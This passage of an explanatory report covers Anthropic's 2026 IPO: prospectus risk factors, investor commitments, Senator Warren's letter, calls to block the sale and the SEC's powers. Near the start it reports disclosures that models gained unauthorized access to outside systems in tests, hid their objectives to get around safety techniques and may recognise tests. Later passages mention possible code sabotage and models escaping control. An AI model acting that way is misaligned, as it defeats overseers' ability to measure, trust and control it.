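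The company called its safeguards "incomplete" and acknowledged that people had already got around them. It also disclosed several incidents in which its models behaved in unintended ways, including gaining unauthorized access to outside systems during tests.

Some of the most worrying passages are about whether Anthropic can still tell if a model is safe. Nolan reports that the company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, and that it warned its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result." In the draft that Reuters read, Anthropic also said its models may know when they are being tested, which it called a "significant limitation" on its safety assessments. The models write a large and growing share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned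 model could undermine the work that is supposed to catch it.

Anthropic also told investors that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities could advance faster than its safety measures. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, saw a conflict between the two that could get worse once public shareholders started asking for better models than competitors have. According to the draft, new models drive Anthropic's revenue, and staying at the frontier inherently requires a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases. Safety work competes with computing power and expensive staff for limited money, and the company described the returns on safety work as unclear. It also wrote that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, though this is uncertain.

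Amodei's warnings had mostly been about what AI might do to the world. The prospectus also described for investors what safety costs the company and why competition makes it hard to slow down. The draft did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research, but the company had said earlier in September that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July.

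Speeches about AI also rarely mention insurance. Anthropic warned that a catastrophic accident might cost more than any insurer, and possibly the whole insurance industry, could pay. This risk is catastrophic rather than existential because most people would survive, but it is one of the clearer ways AI could ruin Anthropic's shareholders.

Anthropic changed its risk factors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 2. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found a new statement that the company "may imminently meet" its Responsible Scaling Policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety rules. Investors can learn more from this statement than from the sentence about extinction, because it gives the company's own expectation, based on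 internal estimates, about something that might happen soon.

### Governments and Amodei's reputation

Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action," Stanciuc reported. This disclosure that its safety warnings might cost investors money is only weak evidence against the theory that Anthropic issued them to raise its share price, because its lawyers would have listed the risk anyway.

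Much of the political risk had already become real. In February Trump directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, including mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk." A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. A divided appeals court panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

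The company warned that the dispute could damage its reputation however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It needed to describe the dispute in some detail because courts have found risk factors misleading when a company wrote that something could happen and left out that it already had. Nolan also lists nationalization among the political risks.

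According to Nolan's headline, Amodei's reputation is also among the risks. When one man's essays and interviews shape how people see a company, attacks on him can hurt the company too. For example, Moreno addressed his letter to Amodei and quoted him, but the letter was about the sale of Anthropic's shares.

### Commitments of $895 billion

The more ordinary financial risks are also very large. In the November amendment, Anthropic put its purchase commitments and leases at about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing power and infrastructure. Rijo describes this as spending over the next two decades, which would be an average of about $45 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

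Anthropic can afford its spending commitments if it keeps growing. But its customers can cut their usage fairly quickly, while some of its own agreements require minimum payments regardless of demand. Mills reports that a failure to meet certain obligations could trigger defaults elsewhere, force the company to repay debts early and threaten its access to computing power. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the company also depends on a few customers and distribution channels for much of its revenue.

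Ordering too little computing power is expensive too. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which costs much more than capacity it books years ahead. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, and named short-term computing as one of the two main causes.

Anthropic's $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year is less alarming than it looks. Mowshowitz explains that it came from revaluing notes as the stock price rose, and that the company's cash flow over those six months was positive, at $3.9 billion. The operating loss was only $693 million.

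The commitments also matter to the argument about slowing down, because a company that has to pay tens of billions of dollars a year for computers needs revenue from new models. In August, Sanders had asked Anthropic to pause, and investors could estimate from the prospectus how expensive a long pause could be.

### Shareholders with little control

People who bought the shares would have little say over any of this. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two special kinds of stock that give control to others:

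- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the board.
- A company owned by Amodei and his six co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors.

Everyone else therefore has at most 49.9% of the votes on those matters, however many shares they buy. According to Law360, Anthropic warned that voting shareholders might find it hard to replace directors and managers.

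Under this arrangement, shareholders could not vote out the board, whether they wanted Anthropic to race ahead or took the extinction warning seriously and wanted the company to stop. Mowshowitz doubted that the trust would do much for safety in particular. He thought it looked like a good governance body and "not an AI safety body," and that the founders and employees together could overrule it.

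### What the length shows

Axios counted the words in the risk sections of several technology companies' IPO filings. Mills gives 69,800 for Anthropic, 50,400 for the quantum computing company Quantinuum and 15,600 for Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. Anthropic's section was about four and a half times as long as Meta's and would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute.

The length of the risk section is good evidence that Anthropic and its lawyers were thorough, but it does not measure danger. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) called the list "unusually exhaustive." Quantinuum's section was more than three times as long as Meta's, though nobody expects quantum computers to cause human extinction. Lawyers write more when a company is complicated, its technology is new or they expect lawsuits, and Mowshowitz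 found much of Anthropic's filing repetitive. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

A long risk section can also make important statements hard to find. The sentence about existential risk takes up less than a tenth of 1% of Anthropic's risk section. Reporters found it easily because it was the most startling thing in the document. A retail investor reading alone might have missed the new sentence in the November amendment, which got much less attention. *The two most interesting risks to Anthropic* (McKim, 2026), a piece for NPR's *Planet Money*, cut the 94-page list down to two risks for its audience.

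SpaceX is a closer comparison than Meta, because it owns the AI developer xAI and published its own prospectus in 2026. Ortutay reports that risk factors took up 38 of more than 250 pages in SpaceX's prospectus, compared with 93 of 335 in Anthropic's. The shorter section might reflect less caution about AI or a different business, since SpaceX is known mainly for rockets and satellites. Mills wrote that Anthropic was the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes," and Reuters wrote that few public companies, if any, had suggested their technology might cause human extinction. If they are right, SpaceX's AI warnings were milder, even though its chief executive, Elon Musk, has also said publicly that AI might destroy humanity.

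OpenAI's prospectus would be the best comparison, but OpenAI had ruled out a listing in 2026, so it did not yet need to publish its risk factors. Semafor named Cooley and Wachtell as the law firms working on OpenAI's offering documents, and they will be able to copy or avoid Anthropic's wording.

### Whether the filing matches what Amodei said

The filing's warning about extinction is weaker than Amodei's public statements. He had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while in the prospectus Anthropic only relayed other people's concerns. The warning also doesn't estimate the chance of disaster, as he had done. Its tone differs from that of his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, in which he described "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable," and doubted that society was mature enough for the power it was about to receive.

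The prospectus's warning about loss of control is about as strong as the one in his speeches, and more specific. In the passages reporters quoted, Anthropic did not repeat his September timetable for a swarm of agents taking over the internet, but it warned that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." It also described weaknesses in its own testing, information that is more useful to an investor than a forecast about the internet.

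Anthropic's plans are in greater tension with its warnings. In his September essay, Amodei gave AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI as a main reason to slow down. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as making the same process, "closing the loop," the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve it. Reuters noted that the company released a new version of its Opus model 10 days after the essay.

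Amodei could reply that he had never offered to slow down alone, and Mowshowitz found the same position in the filing. The essay and the prospectus are therefore consistent, but they leave very different impressions. Someone who had read only headlines about the essay might have thought the company was planning a slowdown, and would have learned from the prospectus that it was not.

Amodei had repeated his fears on television and in essays for years, so a buyer who already knew about them would have trouble claiming that the prospectus concealed them. The difference between his speeches and the prospectus would be a bigger legal problem if he had kept those fears private, because investors could then have accused the company of hiding what its chief executive believed.

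Anthropic also described AI's benefits in the filing, which opened with the technology's potential to speed up science, raise economic growth and bring cures for major diseases within reach. Moreno had asked for more discussion of such benefits. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started the company largely to help the world get AI's benefits and avoid its dangers.

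### Did Amodei's warnings break the quiet-period rules?

Anthropic had announced its draft before Amodei published his June and September essays. If his warnings increased demand for the shares, they might have been illegal offers under the pre-filing rules.

No SEC action over the essays or interviews has become public. That does not mean the SEC has decided against acting, since it took until January 2005 to decide not to pursue Google. In 2004, Google had added an interview in an appendix and a risk factor about a possible violation to its filing. Coverage of Anthropic's filing did not mention either addition.

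Anthropic has a good defense for the September essay. Amodei published it 44 days before the public filing, early enough for the 30-day exception in Rule 163A. But the rule also has a condition about stopping later circulation, which is hard to meet for an essay that anyone could still find online.

Later statements did not have this protection. ABC News published a photograph of Amodei taking questions beside Trump and Mark Zuckerberg after a White House meeting on AI on September 29, 27 days before the filing. But remarks about AI policy are not automatically an offer of shares, and his may not have encouraged anyone to buy them. Reuters had asked Anthropic about the leaked draft the day before the meeting, and the company declined to comment.

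A violation could be expensive, because buyers could undo their purchases and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion. The risk would matter mainly if the share price fell, since nobody would return a share for $83 while it was trading well above that.

### Do investors take any notice?

Brian Mulberry, chief market strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praised the disclosure rules. He told Ortutay that companies have to set out the risks very clearly so that people can decide whether to put "their hard-earned money" into a deal. This assumes that investors read the risk factors and act on them, but research on annual reports suggests that they often don't, or do so slowly.

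*Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, compared US companies' reports with their earlier ones. Buying shares in companies whose wording had barely changed, and betting against those whose wording had changed a lot, earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard models would predict. Prices hardly moved when the reports came out, which suggests that investors overlooked the changes at first. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative.

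Yang Bao and Anindya Datta (2014) used software to sort the risk factors in annual reports into types, then checked whether each type affected how much the share price fluctuated afterward. About two-thirds of the types had no significant effect. Three increased volatility, and five reduced it, perhaps because investors had feared something worse.

Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu (2016) found that investors react more strongly to specific risk factors, measuring specificity by counting details such as names, places, dates and amounts of money. The extinction sentence in Anthropic's prospectus has almost none of these, so it would score much lower than the passage about $895.4 billion of commitments.

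These studies looked at companies whose shares were already trading, so they apply only loosely to an IPO, which has no earlier market price for comparison. The closest substitute for Anthropic was prediction markets, where people bet on its future valuation. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that the company's value fell about 4% on news of slower revenue growth in the third quarter. No similar estimate exists for the existential-risk warning. Its effect would be hard to isolate because Anthropic published it together with its accounts, and investors had known about Amodei's fears for years. Investors applying the findings of *Lazy Prices* might have skipped most of the 69,800 words and compared the October filing with the November amendment.

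## Elizabeth Warren's letter on the share sale

On October 27, 2026, the day after Anthropic published its registration statement, Senator Elizabeth Warren sent Dario Amodei four pages of questions about it and gave him a week to answer. Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who taught bankruptcy law before entering politics, is her party's senior member on the Banking Committee, where Moreno also sits. Unlike Moreno, who had to rely on interviews and posts on X, she could use what the company had told investors about its risks and finances.

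She wrote that the risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital ..." according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail*, who draws on the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of the letter. The committee's Democrats published the letter on October 28. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic一天两被问询 IPO文件引美议员关注*, describes more of its contents for the Chinese technology site DoNews. Between them, the two accounts list these questions:

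- Do Anthropic's safety controls match the capabilities of its models, and how can it ensure that its technology will not become an existential threat to humanity?
- How would going public affect the risks?
- What ties of investment, computing purchases and revenue does it have with large technology companies, including Amazon and Broadcom?
- What spending has it committed to that it cannot cancel?
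- How much of its revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to it?
- How will it justify a valuation that could approach $2 trillion?

### The safety questions

Amodei could not honestly have told Warren how to ensure that AI never threatens humanity. Hubinger had said in September that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and the company had called its safeguards incomplete in its prospectus. A confident answer would have contradicted both statements, and investors could have quoted it in a lawsuit.

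Warren's question about whether controls keep pace with capabilities was easier to answer with evidence. Anthropic had already told investors that its models might improve faster than its safety measures. It could also have told her how it would notice if that happened, who would decide whether to hold back a model, and how much revenue the company was prepared to lose.

Going public could help or hurt safety. Shareholders couldn't vote out Anthropic's board, but they could put pressure on it by selling their shares. A lower share price makes it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep employees who are paid partly in shares. But a listed company also has to publish its accounts every quarter and update its risk factors. Much of the information behind Warren's questions became public only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares.

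Warren had also asked the government about safety. On September 28, she and Richard Blumenthal asked the Treasury to explain its secret, voluntary tests of advanced models, 李 reports. They also asked why the government had not announced an investigation after the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents.

Three House Democrats, Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin, wrote to Amodei on the same day as Warren, but about safety incidents rather than the share sale. They asked five AI companies to report by November 11 any known cases in which a model had escaped control or someone had bypassed its safeguards, and to report new cases within 48 hours, or within 24 if critical infrastructure was involved.

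### How circular dealing works

Warren's questions about investors, suppliers and customers concern "circular dealing," in which a company invests in a business that then spends the money on the investor's products. Suppose a cloud company pays $100 million for 10% of a startup that builds AI models. The startup spends all the money renting the cloud company's computers. The cloud company then buys $40 million of access to the startup's models for its staff.

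The cloud company reports $100 million in new sales and the startup reports $40 million. Both are growing, but neither has received any money from an outside customer. If the growth leads other investors to value the startup at $2 billion, the cloud company's 10% is worth $200 million, and it can also report a $100 million gain on its shares.

The transactions in this example are real. The startup needs the computers, and the cloud company's staff may find the models useful. Such deals are legal if the companies account for them properly, and they can work out well if outside customers arrive later. If none do, the startup can't pay for next year's computers, and the cloud company loses a customer just as its shares in the startup become worthless. Something similar happened around 2001 to Lucent and other telecom equipment makers, which had lent customers money to buy their equipment.

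This is why Warren asked about growth from unconnected customers. Say the startup's revenue triples in a year, from $100 million to $300 million, while sales to its own investors rise from $20 million to $180 million. Sales to everyone else have then risen by 50%, from $80 million to $120 million. That is good growth, but an investor who buys shares expecting revenue to triple every year will be disappointed.

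### How circular is Anthropic's business?

Amazon and Google each own a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion and supply it with computing power, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share*. They also sell access to Claude through their cloud services. In November, seven suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD, agreed to buy $26.0 billion of Anthropic's shares at the offering price. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Adding it Up*, a financial newsletter, calculated that this came to about 313 million shares.

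Warren was therefore right to ask about these ties, but they don't show that Anthropic's growth is an illusion. The suppliers' $26.0 billion was less than five months of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. Anthropic reported that its revenue that quarter was more than 12 times the figure a year earlier. It also reported that more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous 12 months, and few of them can be investors in the company.

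Those figures are still not enough to answer Warren's question. If each of the 11,900 had spent only the minimum, their total would be about $1.2 billion, a small part of Anthropic's revenue, so a few very large customers could account for far more of it. It is also unclear how to count a hospital that buys Claude through Amazon's cloud. The hospital has no ties to Anthropic, but Amazon partly owns Anthropic and so has a reason to promote its model.

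The ties are difficult to trace from public documents. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 10 with its partners' SEC filings from that year. It found eighteen supply, investment or hosting relationships, but only four that both sides named. Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to the cloud company Akamai without naming it in the prospectus. Anthropic may have thought the commitment too small to mention, since it was just over 1% of the company's total commitments. Amazon and Anthropic also valued the same notes differently, by $15.7 billion.

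Before anyone was preparing an IPO, Warren already feared that such partnerships would make the large companies too strong. Senator Warren's office (2025) warned that cloud companies' partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI might break antitrust law and leave customers with fewer choices and higher prices. By the time of the IPO, she also feared that one company's failure could damage the others.

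The partners have less formal control over Anthropic than their stakes suggest. Anthropic's registration statement describes a class of non-voting shares, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners." This helps clarify who runs the company, but not where its revenue comes from.

### Spending that Anthropic cannot cancel

*The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public* (Scherer, 2026) uses the November 2 amendment to count at least $582 billion in commitments to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft that Anthropic cannot cancel. That is about 65% of the $895.4 billion total and roughly six times the company's $96 billion in cash.

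Scherer argues that these commitments are effectively debts, although they do not appear on the balance sheet. They resemble debts in that Anthropic must pay even if its customers leave. But unlike loan repayments, these payments will get Anthropic computers that it can use to earn more. Long contracts can also save money, since Anthropic pays much more for computers that it rents at short notice.

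Whether Anthropic can afford the commitments depends on its growth. Scherer writes that growth slowed to a crawl over the summer. Revenue still rose by nearly half from the second quarter to the third, but it had more than doubled from the first quarter to the second, and a quarterly total can hide a slowdown in the quarter's last weeks.

The $26.0 billion from suppliers would cover less than 5% of the $582 billion. The invented startup's investor, by contrast, paid for all of its computers. Anthropic will have to get most of the money from customers, lenders or other shareholders, including the members of the public who bought shares in November.

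### Who would bear the loss

Moreno had told Amodei to stop alarming people, but Warren treated Anthropic's disclosures as evidence and asked who would pay if the risks came true. Her questions about the company's suppliers and commitments would have been the same if Amodei had taken Moreno's advice and talked only about cures for diseases.

The disclosed commitments are better evidence than the sentence about extinction, which is weak because lawyers would have included it anyway. The commitments are signed contracts for specific amounts, and no lawyer would list hundreds of billions of dollars of them just to be careful.

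Warren had already been asking who would bear the losses from AI. In a January letter, she accused OpenAI of "privatizing profits" while looking for ways to make the public cover the cost of failure, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). In April, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Remarks at Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator Event* (2026), she compared AI finance with the 2008 crisis and said, "I know a bubble when I see one." In June, she and Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require the Office of Financial Research, a federal agency, to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026) quotes her complaint about "shadowy forms of debt and balance sheet magic."

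At a hearing on the day she introduced the bill, Warren said the public should share in AI's success and not be "left holding the bag for whatever goes wrong," according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks of Unregulated Big Tech* (2026). The phrase appeared again in the headline of Common Dreams' coverage of her October letter, *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'* (2026).

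If Anthropic went bankrupt, its creditors, including suppliers with unpaid bills, would generally be paid before its shareholders. A supplier that bought $1 billion of shares and sold Anthropic $5 billion of computing might still make money overall if the shares became worthless, while a retired teacher who bought shares at $83 would have no such sales to offset the loss.

The share price could also fall further before early investors lost money. Amazon holds notes, a kind of loan, that convert into a fixed 1.84 billion shares. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that these would be worth about $152.8 billion at the offering price. Amazon would probably still have a large profit if the price halved, because it agreed to the terms years earlier. Fortune (2026) had predicted in June that Amazon and Google would be among the biggest winners from the listing.

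The day after Warren sent her letter, Bloomberg reported that Anthropic might reserve 15% to 20% of the IPO for retail investors. That would be between $9 billion and $12 billion of the roughly $61 billion the company later planned to raise. Dina reports that Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said individuals are "less sensitive to price" than institutions, which lets the banks charge more for the shares.

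People can also end up owning Anthropic shares without choosing to, because funds that track a stock index buy shares in the companies that join it, and many Americans keep their retirement savings in such funds. Warren's phrase about the "public capital markets" covers these people as well as those Moreno wrote about, whom Amodei was asking to invest. On November 18, the day before trading began, Warren issued another statement. Common Dreams' *Critics Warn of Potential Threat to 'Entire Financial System'* (2026) reports that she and other critics saw the sale as a danger to the global financial system.

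Her argument is much stronger for financial losses than for extinction. If an AI company fails, an earlier share sale can shift the losses from Amazon to a retired teacher, but if AI killed everyone, it would make no difference who had owned the shares.

### No public answer

Anthropic did not immediately respond when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about the letter, and it is not known to have answered Warren publicly, either by her November 3 deadline or afterward. It was free to ignore her because her party was in the minority on the committee, though the midterm elections, held on the day of the deadline, could change that. 杨 found no public sign at the end of October that the letter had delayed the sale, and trading began 16 days after the deadline.

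Anthropic also had a legal reason to be careful. The pre-filing ban on offers no longer applied, but SEC rules still restricted what the company could write about the shares outside the prospectus. If Anthropic had told Warren how much of its growth came from unconnected customers, and the figure was important enough to affect the share price, investors would have needed it too. The proper place for it was an amended prospectus.

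Anthropic amended the prospectus the day before the deadline, adding the new figures on its commitments and third-quarter results. Nothing public suggests that it did so because of Warren, and companies routinely add new results before a sale. Still, the amendment gave buyers more protection than a private reply to a senator would have, because they could sue under Section 11 if the figures in it were wrong.

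## The calls to block the share sale, and how it went

Warren asked Anthropic hard questions about its finances but did not ask it to call off the share sale. Several people outside Congress did, for very different reasons.

### Who wanted the sale stopped

David Sacks called for a halt to Anthropic's IPO two days after Jacob Coxon resigned, as Perfil's *David Sacks exige investigar a Anthropic y frenar su salida a bolsa* (2026) reported on September 10. Sacks said the IPO "must be paused" until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, according to Direct Message News. This is a little surprising, because Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. He may have expected an investigation to embarrass the company whether or not Coxon was right.

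*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* (2026), an opinion essay published by Common Dreams on October 13, made the safety argument for delay. It argued that it was wrong for a company to warn that its products might be catastrophic for humanity and then offer shares to the public while no public authority could evaluate the danger or stop deployment.

The drug industry already works roughly this way. A biotech startup often goes public years before it has a drug to sell, and its prospectus warns that the drug might harm patients. Few people object, because the Food and Drug Administration decides whether the drug reaches the market. No US agency had comparable power over AI models in October 2026, although the Commerce Department had restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June.

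Anthropic had released models for years with private investors' money, so it didn't need an IPO to keep doing so. Postponing the sale would have delayed $81.3 billion in new funds, which might have slowed the company down, but it already had $96 billion in cash. A rule that applied only to companies that disclosed a catastrophic risk would also reward companies for disclosing less. Congress could avoid this by tying the rule to what a company's models can do.

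Mark Levine, New York City's elected comptroller, made a similar demand as an investor. He oversees pension funds that managed $330 billion at the end of August and provide benefits to more than 750,000 people, according to 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官，要求充分解决AI安全与治理问题前暂停IPO* (2026). In a letter to Amodei the same week as the essay, he urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). He warned that a catastrophic accident after the listing could sharply lower the share price.

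方's *Anthropic 拚 2 兆美元 IPO 紐約審計長警告 AI 風險* (2026) reports that Levine cited Anthropic's own findings that autonomous models might sabotage code, help with fraud or manipulate information. The city's funds held only about $7 million of Anthropic, or roughly $2 of every $100,000 they managed, so he had little leverage as an owner. Still, pension funds are large potential buyers, and Anthropic contacted him within days, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reports that Levine renewed his warnings on November 2 and also complained about shareholders' weak rights.

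By then Anthropic had published its accounts, so critics could make a financial case against the sale. Matt Scherer made one in Tech Policy Press on November 2, calling on the SEC to block it. He had just co-written a report on the AI bubble for two groups critical of Wall Street and big business. Scherer pointed to the $582 billion in commitments that Anthropic can't cancel and doubted that the company could earn enough to pay them. He argued that businesses may not want ever more expensive models, that competition makes it hard to raise prices, and that high costs make it hard to lower prices. He cited a study in which the share of Americans using AI at work fell from 46% in the summer of 2025 to 33% a year later.

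Anthropic's sales were growing fast, which doesn't fit this picture of weak demand very well. Fewer people may be using AI at work, but those who do may be spending far more on it. Scherer's point about prices is harder to dismiss, because if several companies sell equally good models, customers can insist on prices that leave little profit, however much they buy.

Also on November 2, the writer Naomi Klein and the comedian Ilana Glazer asked lawmakers to tax billionaires' wealth and keep AI companies off the stock market. EconoTimes' *Klein and Glazer Urge Wealth Taxes and a Block on AI IPOs* (2026) summarizes their *Guardian* column, in which they warned that IPOs could shift the risk of failure to ordinary savers. Common Dreams' *Naomi Klein and Illana Glaser Have a Message* (2026) mentions workers' retirement savings in particular.

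No member of Congress is known to have endorsed any of these demands.

### What the SEC can refuse or suspend

Section 8 of the Securities Act gives the SEC much less power than a general right to refuse a share sale. Anthropic's statement in June that it would have the option to go public "after the SEC completes its review" makes that power sound broader than it is.

Under Section 8(a), a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing unless the SEC intervenes. Companies usually add a sentence that keeps postponing this date, to give themselves time to answer the staff's comments and choose when to price the shares. When they are ready, they ask the SEC to "accelerate" the effective date to a particular day and hour.

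The SEC must consider the public interest and the protection of investors when it decides on such a request. A critic could argue that this broad language lets it refuse a request from a company whose product might kill everyone. A company that was refused could still delete the postponing sentence and wait out the 20 days. Companies became interested in this route during the government shutdown of October 2025, when the SEC had too few staff to review filings normally. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block* reports that the agency helped companies waiting for review by letting them leave a specific price out of their filings.

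The SEC's powers to block a sale are narrower:

- Section 8(b) lets it refuse to let a registration statement take effect if the statement is visibly incomplete or inaccurate in a material respect. It must notify the company within 10 days of the filing and offer a hearing. The refusal lasts until the company fixes the document.
- Section 8(d) lets it issue a "stop order" at any time, even after trading has begun, if the statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that it should have included. The company is again entitled to a hearing, and the SEC must lift the order once the company has corrected the statement.
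- Section 8(e) lets it investigate whether to issue a stop order, and demand documents and testimony.

None of these powers lets the SEC stop a sale because an accurately disclosed risk is alarming. If a company stated accurately and prominently that its product had a one-in-four chance of killing everyone, the SEC would have no ground under Section 8 to object to that risk. If the company knew of the risk and omitted it, the SEC could stop the sale until the company added it. So by disclosing the risk to humanity, Anthropic made it harder for the SEC to block the sale over that risk.

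The Common Dreams essay therefore gave the SEC nothing to act on, and its author was right to look to Congress. The law is a bigger problem for Scherer, who wanted the SEC to act. He found the commitments in Anthropic's own filing, so the company had not hidden them. He also pointed out that the 2026 results were unaudited, but the SEC requires audits of full years and accepts unaudited figures for the months since. The $15.7 billion difference between Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes was a better lead, although two companies can reach different valuations without either breaking the rules.

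Sacks came closest to asking for something the law allows. The SEC could have investigated whether Coxon knew of material facts that Anthropic had left out of its prospectus. But the prospectus covered Coxon's main public accusations, in milder language.

Once a stock is trading, a separate law lets the SEC suspend trading for up to 10 business days if the public interest requires it. The agency usually does this when it doubts the available information about a company or suspects manipulation. Ten business days would not give Congress enough time to set up an AI regulator.

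The SEC is not known to have answered any of the calls to block Anthropic's share sale. Its chairman, Paul Atkins, wanted more companies to go public, and the agency let the registration take effect in time for the sale. SEC staff normally wait at least 20 business days after a filing takes effect before publishing their comments on it, so at the start of December outsiders still couldn't see what the staff had asked Anthropic to change.

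### What a merit review would have asked

Some American regulators have had the power to reject an offering because it was a bad deal for investors. In 1911 Kansas passed a law that let its banking commissioner stop a company from selling shares if its business plan was unfair or did not promise investors a fair return. Many other states adopted similar laws, and this kind of judgment became known as merit review.

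When Congress passed the Securities Act in 1933, it chose to require disclosure instead of government approval. President Franklin Roosevelt had told Congress that the federal government should not appear to approve new securities or guarantee that they were sound. Every prospectus still has to state on its cover that the SEC has not approved or disapproved of the shares.

Apple's IPO is the most famous example of merit review. In December 1980, Massachusetts regulators kept residents from buying the shares because they considered the price too high. Residents who would have bought and held them missed one of the best investments in history, but the regulators could not have known that, and many other expensive young companies failed. In 1996 Congress barred states from applying merit review to shares listed on the major exchanges, so no state could have applied it to Anthropic's Nasdaq listing.

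Merit regulators often object when insiders hold special voting rights, as Anthropic's founders do. They also check how much the banks are paid for the sale. Anthropic would probably have passed that test. The banks collected $550 million, according to In These Times' *The Superintelligence Racket*, more than they made on SpaceX's IPO but only about 0.7% of the money raised.

A merit review could cover Levine's complaint about shareholder rights and most of Scherer's essay. It would not cover the extinction warning, because a merit regulator judges whether the deal is fair to the buyer. A buyer who accepts the danger may be getting a fair deal while people who bought nothing face the same danger. Even if the SEC could conduct merit reviews, addressing the danger raised in the Common Dreams essay would still have required a regulator for the AI models themselves.

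A company can also choose to delay a share sale without a regulator's order. In September, Sam Altman called a stock market debut for OpenAI "ill-advised" (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*).

### The sale

In October, the stock market looked more likely than any regulator to stop Anthropic's share sale. 方 reports that rising interest rates had led the smart-ring maker Oura and the insurer Bamboo to postpone their IPOs. Only five larger companies had gone public in September, raising $1.9 billion in total.

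Anthropic raised more than 40 times as much by itself. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each for $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News, which cites the pricing document the company filed with the SEC. This was a third more than the roughly $61 billion it had planned to raise earlier in the month. The sale passed SpaceX's as the biggest IPO ever, according to *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026).

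The shares, offered at $83, opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17. Someone who bought in the offering was $14.17 a share ahead at the close, while someone who bought at the first trade was $14.33 behind. Retail investors could have been in either group. Revell reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares for them, which would be 196 million shares, or about $16.3 billion at the offer price. Retail investors who got shares in the offering had not yet suffered the losses Warren and Scherer feared, but those who missed out and bought at the open paid about a third more.

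The shares fell on a bad day for the whole market. *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that major US indexes hit seven-month lows because investors were worried about the outlook for AI. Asian markets fell by up to 4% early the next morning, and Nvidia's shares also tumbled that day. Anthropic's stock would have to fall almost 15% from its first close before buyers who still held it could claim any Section 11 damages.

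### Did investors believe the warnings?

The sale found enough buyers despite the warnings, but those buyers may still have believed them. An investor might accept Amodei's 25% chance that things go really, really badly and assume the shares would then be worthless. If she thinks they would otherwise be worth $130, she should be willing to pay up to $97.50, ignoring interest. Another investor might think the danger is imaginary and value the shares at $97.50. Both could have bought at the close, and the price doesn't show which of them was typical. Even a firm believer might ignore the risk of extinction when valuing shares, since no other investment would do better if it happened.

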